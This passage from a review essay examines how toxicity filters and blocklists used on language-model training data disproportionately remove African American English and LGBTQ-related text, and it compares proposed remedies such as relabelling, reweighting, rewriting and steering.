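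*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to rewrite a chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE, using 100 conversations from areas such as health care, education and customer service. Twelve university students who often used AAE rated the chatbot best in standard English on every measure, including trustworthiness and suitability for its role, and generally liked heavy AAE least.

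The result was different for speech. The eight students who rated it preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and rated that voice highest when it spoke standard English. Light AAE in the same voice also scored higher than the standard chatbot on some measures, including warmth.

The students may have been rejecting poor imitations of AAE and not AAE itself. The heavy versions relied on phonetic spellings, and raters commented that most of the models sounded like young men, although the intended speaker was a middle-aged woman. The researchers also rewrote only the chatbot's lines, so the chatbot spoke AAE to users whose lines were unchanged. This mismatch would be strange coming from a doctor or teacher, and it doesn't show how the students would feel about a chatbot that replied in AAE when they used AAE themselves.

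Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations and found that they mostly wanted either mainstream English or an option to switch. Participants preferred mainstream English for email but were more open to a system that adapted automatically in text messages. Similarly, one person Cunningham and colleagues interviewed loved automatic corrections in work emails but turned them off for texts.

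Some evidence points to a preference for Black chatbots. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes a study of text chatbots for psychotherapy in which African American participants had the strongest preference of any group for a chatbot of their own race. But that study was about the chatbot's racial identity, and a chatbot can present itself as Black without using AAE.

These studies weaken the objection to filters that make a chatbot less likely to respond in AAE by default. They don't justify making it unable to respond in AAE, since many participants wanted the choice. They also don't justify removing AAE from training data, because a model learns to understand and write a dialect from the same text.

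The distinction also does little for people whose identities trigger filters when mentioned. If a gay user asks for a love story about two men, a model that understands the request but leaves out the couple has failed.

### Reclaimed slurs

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) criticised C4's word list in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a widely cited paper on the risks of large language models. They argued that banning words such as "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, weakens the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. If developers filter out these communities' conversations, a model loses examples of people reclaiming slurs and describing marginalised identities positively. More of what it learns about those groups then comes from outsiders, some of them hostile.

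Because a language model belongs to no group, Welbl and colleagues do not consider it safe for a model to use reclaimed terms at all.

They acknowledge that this would be wrong for some applications but don't name any. Autocomplete is a likely case, because the message goes out in the user's name. Translation is another, because softening a character's words would misrepresent the original.

The two positions are compatible, because Bender and colleagues were writing about training data and Welbl and colleagues about output. A model could learn from posts that reclaim a slur, recognise a friendly use of it in a user's message, and still not use the word itself. The positions conflict only if a developer tries to keep slurs out of the output by removing every page that contains one from the training data.

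The argument about identity is weaker for AAE as a whole than for slurs, because a phrase like "he working" means the same whoever says it, while a slur can change from friendly to abusive when the speaker changes. A model isn't African American, but it isn't white either, so the argument favours standard English only if standard English belongs to nobody in particular. Some AAE speakers don't experience it that way. One interviewee told Cunningham and colleagues that hearing certain voices forces "a subconscious acceptance of what is proper".

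### Whether the benefits justify the harm

The strongest argument for filtering is that it also protects some of the people it harms. Xu and colleagues note that many toxic comments target marginalised groups. A model trained on such comments may repeat them to members of those groups. Welbl and colleagues confirmed with human ratings that filtering reduces this risk.

Deas and colleagues warn that adding more AAE to a corpus could spread distorted ideas of the dialect, and could threaten privacy if developers collect the text without the community's consent. In a study by Sandoval and colleagues, Mixtral caricatured the dialect by continuing an interview with spellings such as "fo' me tuh concentrate", and an annotator strongly agreed that it sounded like mockery.

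Critics can accept that filtering protects minorities and still object to the filters developers use. As in a disparate impact case, they can ask whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm. Welbl and colleagues think one may be possible, calling the trade-off "not necessarily unavoidable" if classifiers become less biased. Word lists also protect poorly against caricature, since C4's list left in advertisements that imitate AAE. But if no alternative protects people as well, critics must show that the harm outweighs the protection, not just that a disparity exists.

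An invented example shows what that comparison involves. Suppose a filter has the following effects on a chatbot's replies.

| | AAE speakers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | Fall from 2% to 0.5% | Fall from 2% to 0.5% |
| Useless replies | Rise from 10% to 13% | Rise from 5% to 6% |

Let *k* be the number of useless replies that are as bad as one abusive reply. For every 100 replies, the filter prevents 1.5 abusive ones, so it makes a group better off if

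1.5 × *k* > additional useless replies per 100

The filter therefore helps AAE speakers only if *k* is above 2, but it helps other users if *k* is above about 0.7. If *k* is 1, the filter helps other users and makes AAE speakers worse off. If AAE speakers are 5% of all users, the average increase in useless replies is 1.1 per 100, so the filter still looks beneficial on average. A developer who checked only the average would not notice that the filter hurts AAE speakers.

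If *k* is 5, the filter helps everyone, but AAE speakers still gain about 30% less than other users (4.5 compared with 6.5, measured in useless replies avoided).

### Disagreements about facts and about values

A developer could measure the percentages in the example by testing a chatbot with and without the filter on users from both groups. Researchers could also settle how much current models lose when developers filter their training data, and whether AAE speakers would still prefer standard English from a chatbot that spoke the dialect well. Critics and defenders should be able to agree on what evidence would change their minds on these factual questions.

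No experiment can determine *k*. A survey could find out how much people dislike abusive replies compared with useless ones, but their answers would differ, and someone would have to decide whose to use. Measurements also can't show whether a developer should go by the average user or by the group that does worst, or whether a filter is unfair if it helps everyone but helps some people less. They can't settle whether treating a dialect as offensive wrongs its speakers even when they suffer no measurable loss.

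Some disputes involve both facts and values. How many speakers of African American English (AAE) find a text offensive is a factual question, but whether their judgement should override that of other readers is a question of values.

Participants in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues often wanted to choose which English a chatbot uses. Developers could likewise let each user set *k* in an output filter by choosing how strict it is. They can't do this with a training filter, because the same filter applies to everyone who uses the model.

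## Ways to reduce the disparity

Developers can try to narrow the gap between groups by correcting the classifier, changing what happens to the text it flags, or changing how the language model learns from that text. Most experiments have tried correcting the classifier, since retraining one costs far less than training a language model. But a fairer classifier helps users only if the model trained with it also becomes fairer, and hardly anyone has measured whether it does.

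### Adding harmless mentions of identities

When Dixon and colleagues added harmless sentences containing identity terms to their training data, they aimed for a particular balance. Comments with a given term should be toxic no more often than comments in general. If *n* comments contain the term, *t* of them are toxic, and *q* is the overall share of toxic comments, the number of harmless examples to add is

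*t* / *q* − *n*

For "gay", the researchers' published frequencies imply that about 370 of 640 comments were toxic. Lowering that share to *q*, 9.6%, takes roughly 3,200 added sentences. The researchers added only 4,620 sentences for all words, so most of them probably contained "gay". They also balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short.

The method takes little work. The added sentences came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 sentences found that 99.5% were. Adding them reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by more than a quarter, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after).

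Balancing the data can make the simple word-count model miss more abuse, because it reduces the weight of "gay" to zero. The score of "I am a gay man" falls from 58% to about 10%, but so does the score of "Nobody wants gay people here". A neural network can still use the other words in the sentence. In the experiment, the differences between terms in how often the network missed toxic sentences became slightly smaller, and its AUC on the template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960.

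A more drastic option is to hide the identity term from the classifier, which Garg and colleagues call blindness. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then get the same score. The drawback is that a sentence can be an insult when it is about one group and an ordinary remark when it is about another, and the classifier would give both the same score.

Both methods need a list of terms, so neither transfers easily to African American English (AAE). A developer could add harmless AAE tweets to the training data, but someone would first have to decide which tweets are harmless, and the annotators may have got that same judgement wrong.

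### Automated debiasing for dialect

Automated debiasing changes how a classifier learns from its existing labels, to avoid collecting new human judgements. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of debiasing on the 2018 collection of abusive tweets in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*.

The first method trains two models together. A small one receives only the dialect classifier's probabilities, and the full one receives the whole tweet. Where dialect alone predicts the label, the full model gains little from learning the same association. The developer discards the small model after training. The second method removes two thirds of the training tweets, in the hope that the rest contain fewer misleading patterns. One version, AFLite, drops tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly. Another keeps the "hard" third, the tweets whose labels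 the classifier was least sure of during training.

The table shows false positives on AAE tweets from the 2018 collection and the share of tweets flagged in a different collection, which contains tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

| Training data or method | False positives, AAE | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, no debiasing | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
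| Two models together | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite third | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Training on the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify reduced false positives on AAE tweets, but left the difference between Black and white authors almost unchanged. Training two models together narrowed that difference no more than randomly discarding two thirds of the tweets did.

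The methods did better on harmless mentions of identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". Training on the hard third of the data cut false positives on tweets with such mentions from 10.2% to 6.3% without lowering accuracy. A two-model version that targeted swear words cut false positives on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but it also lowered the classifier's overall F1 from 92.3 to 85.6.

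Zhou and colleagues also measured false positives on tweets containing slurs and other potentially offensive names for minorities, some of them reclaimed. The published rates are consistent with a test set of only 14 harmless tweets containing these terms. The original classifier wrongly flagged 12 of them and the best debiased one flagged 10, so the test provides very little evidence about reclaimed slurs.

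### Correcting the labels

The last row of the table comes from changing the labels themselves. The researchers gave GPT-3 four example pairs and had it rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English (WAE). If annotators had labelled the AAE tweet toxic but a classifier labelled the WAE version harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers read 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average.

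Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest difference between Black and white authors. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels, so some of a fairer classifier's correct predictions may be counted as errors.

The improvement for Black authors is uncertain. The test used 12,000 tweets, and about 9% of the survey's participants were African American. If they wrote a similar share of the tweets, the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% amounts to about 20 tweets.

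The examples in the paper also suggest that the method mostly corrected labels on profanity. GPT-3 rewrote a tweet that used a swear word to mean "like" as "Retweet if you like this!", which the classifier labeled harmless. A white-aligned tweet with the same swear word would have kept its toxic label. This difference could be seen as a correction for dialect or as a double standard for swearing. The researchers warn against using the method in a real system, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE.

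Instead they recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the tweets, though they did not test this. It could help, given how much a note about the dialect changed annotators' answers. But recruiting by race alone may not be enough, since Black and white participants in *Annotators with Attitudes* did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE posts. AAE speakers also disagree with each other, so a developer would need several to label each text, which is expensive.

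Annotators from a group can also raise toxicity scores. The LGBTQ raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* recognised abuse that the control raters missed. A classifier trained on their labels would remove more of that abuse, which is an improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the group's removal rate.

### Separating topic from intent

A classifier that labels pages only as safe or toxic has no suitable label for a news report about a lynching or a health page about sexual abuse. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) added a third label. Their classifier, HarmFormer, sorts web pages into safe, topical (discussing something harmful without promoting it) and toxic, separately for each of five kinds of harm. A developer can then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

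The distinction between topical and toxic pages matters most for hate and violence. The Microsoft researchers estimate that 2.8% of C4's pages discuss these subjects without promoting them, while 0.3% are toxic. A filter that removed every page on the subject would delete about nine topical pages, such as news reports and histories, for each toxic one.

HarmFormer is weakest on hate and violence, where its F1 for toxic pages is 0.51, compared with 0.85 over all harms and 0.91 for sexual content. Many of its false positives are pages that report a hateful incident without endorsing it. These scores measure agreement with labels from a GPT-4o prompt, not with human labels. The prompt's F1 for hate and violence was only 0.67 when measured against two human experts' labels on 491 pages.

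HarmFormer also flags more text than Perspective. On a public test set from OpenAI, it caught 84% of the toxic texts, compared with 55% for Perspective. But the published precision figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless texts, compared with about 5% for Perspective. Mendu and colleagues did not break down the errors by dialect or identity, and they left it to future work to train a language model on the filtered pages. The third label is a good idea, but nobody has yet shown that HarmFormer would keep more text about minorities than Perspective does.

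### Dropping the blocklist or moving the threshold

The simplest remedy for a blocklist is to stop using it. A list can be badly suited to a corpus. For example, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "b*tch" in a collection of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a dog or another animal.

Dropping C4's list would bring back AAE and pages about same-sex relationships, but also pornography and caricatures of the dialect, and a model trained on the result would probably write more toxic text. A compromise is to delete only the sentences that contain a listed word. The pages that the list removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, so deleting one 25-token sentence would remove less than 2% of a page that long. This works well for a long article with one swear word, but on a pornographic page it would keep every sentence without a listed word.

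A developer could set a higher threshold for a group whose harmless text the classifier flags too often. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated classifier, the false positive rate was 17% for group A and 5% for group B. To lower A's rate to 5%, the developer would have to keep about 70% of the 300 documents that the filter removed from A. Those would include 95 harmless documents and 116 toxic ones.

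Raising the toxicity threshold for a group's text is a better tradeoff if the classifier overrates that text's toxicity, as Perspective's early model did with "homosexual", because the higher threshold then corrects an error. For African American English (AAE) in web text, though, the dialect classifier is too inaccurate to identify the group, so a more lenient threshold would mostly spare pages that contain no AAE.

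### Reweighting what remains

A developer can also leave the filter unchanged and give more weight to the kinds of text it removed too much of. The best-documented case involves images. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and found that this made the model's gender bias worse. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew mostly men, and one trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

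As OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains, the company trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and then gave each remaining picture the weight

P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and it counts four times as much in training. OpenAI chose a weak classifier because every picture that survives the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would give all the survivors the same weight and correct nothing. A weak classifier detects only broad categories that have become rarer, such as pictures of women.

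The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. After reweighting, both were within 1% of their original frequencies. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples the company had already found. OpenAI's account does not include a figure for this improvement.

For a group of documents, the average weight needed is the group's share before filtering divided by its share after. With *R*(A) as the group's removal rate and *R* as the overall rate,

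weight = (1 − *R*) / (1 − *R*(A))

Pages labelled AAE in C4 would need a weight of about 1.5, which seems practical. Those in FineWeb-Edu would need a weight of more than 30 to regain their share of FineWeb, so the model would in effect train on the same few pages many times and could memorise them.

Reweighting the training data toward African American English (AAE) cannot restore documents that a filter has removed. C4's word list removed documents with a dropped copula more often than documents with other features of AAE, and repeating the surviving documents preserves that imbalance. Reweighting would also amplify the keyword lists and advertisements that the dialect classifier mistakes for AAE.

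For the next version of its image generator, OpenAI changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI says the looser filters gave it more training data and made the model less biased against generating women, but again gives no figures. Where possible, this remedy is more attractive because the model gets new examples instead of repeated ones.

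### Rewriting toxic passages

Old books and newspapers contain a lot of prejudice, but a developer who trains only on public-domain text has too little text to delete much of it. Arnett and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that adds warnings to toxic texts or rewrites them instead of deleting them. Their classifier, Celadon, scores each text from 0 to 3 on five scales, four for discrimination (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability) and one for violence. If the scores total 4 to 6, or any single score is 3, the language model Llama 3.1 writes a content warning. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the text to remove the toxicity, under instructions to otherwise keep the style, tone and choice of words.

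The pipeline has one clear advantage over deletion for minority text. If Celadon flags a harmless passage by mistake, Llama can classify it as harmless and return it unchanged, whereas deletion would remove it.

However, rewriting could remove a dialect from a corpus while keeping every document. Language models tend to favor standard English, so a model told to clean up a passage in AAE may also remove the AAE grammar, even if it is told to preserve the style. Rewriting can also misrepresent what the original text said. When a text expressed only a toxic belief, Llama rewrote the whole text to oppose that belief.

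Arnett and colleagues used Llama to generate their labels, after comparing several models' ratings with human ratings of a small set of passages. They evaluated Celadon against those labels but did not report how the pipeline affects a trained language model or any group's text. The pipeline is a proposal with working tools, and its effect on the disparity is unknown.

### Marking toxic text

A developer can leave toxic text in the corpus and label it, as Google did with PaLM 2's control tokens. The model learns how text with each label tends to continue, so the developer can then ask for non-toxic text. Soldaini and colleagues note that Google's report gives too few details about the method to reproduce it. They say the report includes statistics on how often some identities appear in the data, but these don't show how well the model handles those identities.

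If the marks are biased, the model will learn the bias. In the earlier example, deleting the text a filter flagged reduced a dialect's share of a corpus from 1% to 0.67%. If the developer marks that text as toxic instead of deleting it, the dialect makes up 0.67% of the text marked non-toxic. A model that learned the marks perfectly and always wrote in the non-toxic mode would produce the dialect as rarely as a model trained on the filtered corpus.

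Even so, a model should understand a dialect better when filters mark text rather than delete it, because the model still learns from the marked text. For someone who wants to be understood in AAE and answered in standard English, as some participants in the studies of chatbots did, marking might remove most of the harm. Testing this prediction would require measuring the loss on harmless AAE in models trained with marking, with deletion and with neither.

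### Keeping toxic text to steer away from it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained billion-parameter models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very loose rules. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied 4chan's share from 0 to 25%. They then used a steering method that finds the direction separating toxic from harmless text in the model's internal state, and pushes the state away from the toxic side while the model writes.

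Their explanation is geometric. A model represents more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If *v* is the toxicity direction and *w* the direction of another concept, both of length 1, the researchers measure entanglement as

the largest |*v* · *w*| over all other concepts

If the directions for toxicity and another concept have a cosine similarity of 0.8, each unit of steering along the toxicity direction also moves the model's internal state 0.8 units along the other. In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled with others as they added more examples of it. Suppressing toxicity should therefore disturb other concepts less in a model that has seen plenty of toxic text.

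The table shows toxicity scores from Perspective on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss on OpenWebText.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
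| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it scored lower on ToxiGen than the C4 model did with strong steering, and had a much lower loss. The advantage is less general than the title suggests, because on RealToxicityPrompts the 4chan model with medium steering did about as well as the C4 model with strong steering, at nearly the same loss. The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text and became more toxic again above that share.

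Li and colleagues also compared two ways of marking toxic text in the corpus. When they put a sentence before each text to indicate whether it was toxic, the ToxiGen score fell to 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score was 30.1, hardly lower than without marking. So how well marking works also depends heavily on the test.

None of the paper's main results measures coverage of a dialect or a group. OpenWebText contains almost no AAE, so the reported loss would barely change even if the model's coverage of the dialect collapsed. ToxiGen's toxic prompts concern 13 demographic groups, but a model can lower its Perspective score on them by not mentioning the group. PPLM, which also shifts a model's internal state, made GPT-2 worse at modeling tweets that mention identities.

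The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps the text that filters usually remove. All the models trained on C4, from which the word list had already removed such text, and the 4chan posts did not replace it. Those posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, where friendly mentions of minorities are presumably scarce. Adding them might make the model's representation of toxicity more precise, or it might strengthen the association between abuse and words like "gay" and "Muslim", in which case steering away from toxicity would suppress those words too. An obvious next step would be to measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for identities.

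### Gains in classifiers and gains in models

The table sorts the remedies by where researchers have seen a gap between groups narrow.

| Remedy | Where a gap narrowed |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless identity mentions | Classifier |
| Automated debiasing | Classifier, slightly |
| Relabelling AAE tweets | Classifier |
| Reweighting | Training data, and selected examples from an image model |
| Looser broad filters with narrow additions | Image model, by the developer's account |
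| Topical label, rewriting, control tokens, steering with toxic data | Not measured |

The evidence for trained models is therefore limited to one company's two accounts of its own image generators, neither of which includes a figure for the model. None of these experiments shows a smaller gap in a language model's coverage of a dialect or an identity.

A fairer classifier may not change the language model much, either. Relabelling reduced false positives on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 12.7%, a fall of about a quarter. But a filter that used the new classifier would keep 87.3% of the harmless AAE tweets instead of 83.2%, which gives the model only 5% more text to learn from. The gain could be larger with a very strict threshold, which removes far more harmless text, but the debiased classifiers have not been tested there. Training two otherwise identical language models, one on a corpus filtered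 with the original classifier and one on a corpus filtered with the corrected classifier, would settle the question.

### Auditing removals before training

Counting what a filter removes takes almost no computing time compared with training. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI compared how often selected words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The comparison covered hundreds of millions of captions, took a few minutes on the company's computers, and showed that filtering had affected the frequencies of "woman" and "man" differently. Language-model developers could run the same comparison for "gay", "deaf" or "Muslim" before training starts.

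Word counts give removal rates but not error rates, so someone also has to read samples of the pages. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 of the 10,000 pages that mention a group. A reader finds that 40 of 100 sampled removed pages are harmless, as are 95 of 100 sampled remaining pages. These samples imply that the filter removed 400 harmless pages and kept 8,550, a false positive rate of about 4.5%. Allowing for sampling error in the sample of removed pages, the rate is probably between 3.4% and 5.5%. Reading 200 pages per group is enough to detect a large disparity, but not a small one.

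Auditing a filter's effect on dialect takes more work. If only two in five pages labelled African American English (AAE) contain the dialect, a reader who needs 100 real examples has to go through about 250 pages, and that reader should speak AAE. The choice of groups also matters, because an audit by country, like Dolma's, misses AAE.

OpenAI's audit also showed that most of the pictures its filters had removed, roughly 5% of the dataset, did not violate the company's policy. The company had set its thresholds to miss as little prohibited content as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. That reasoning is sound for graphic violence but weaker for a dialect, because a developer who doesn't know that the text is missing has no reason to add it later.

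Publishing the removed text lets outsiders run these checks for groups the developer didn't think of. Most of what researchers know about the effects of C4's word list comes from the version of the corpus that Dodge and colleagues released without applying the list. Publication is risky because the removed text includes real abuse, and Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the toxic passages in their own release. A developer who finds that risk too high could publish the web addresses of the removed pages and the rule that removed each one.
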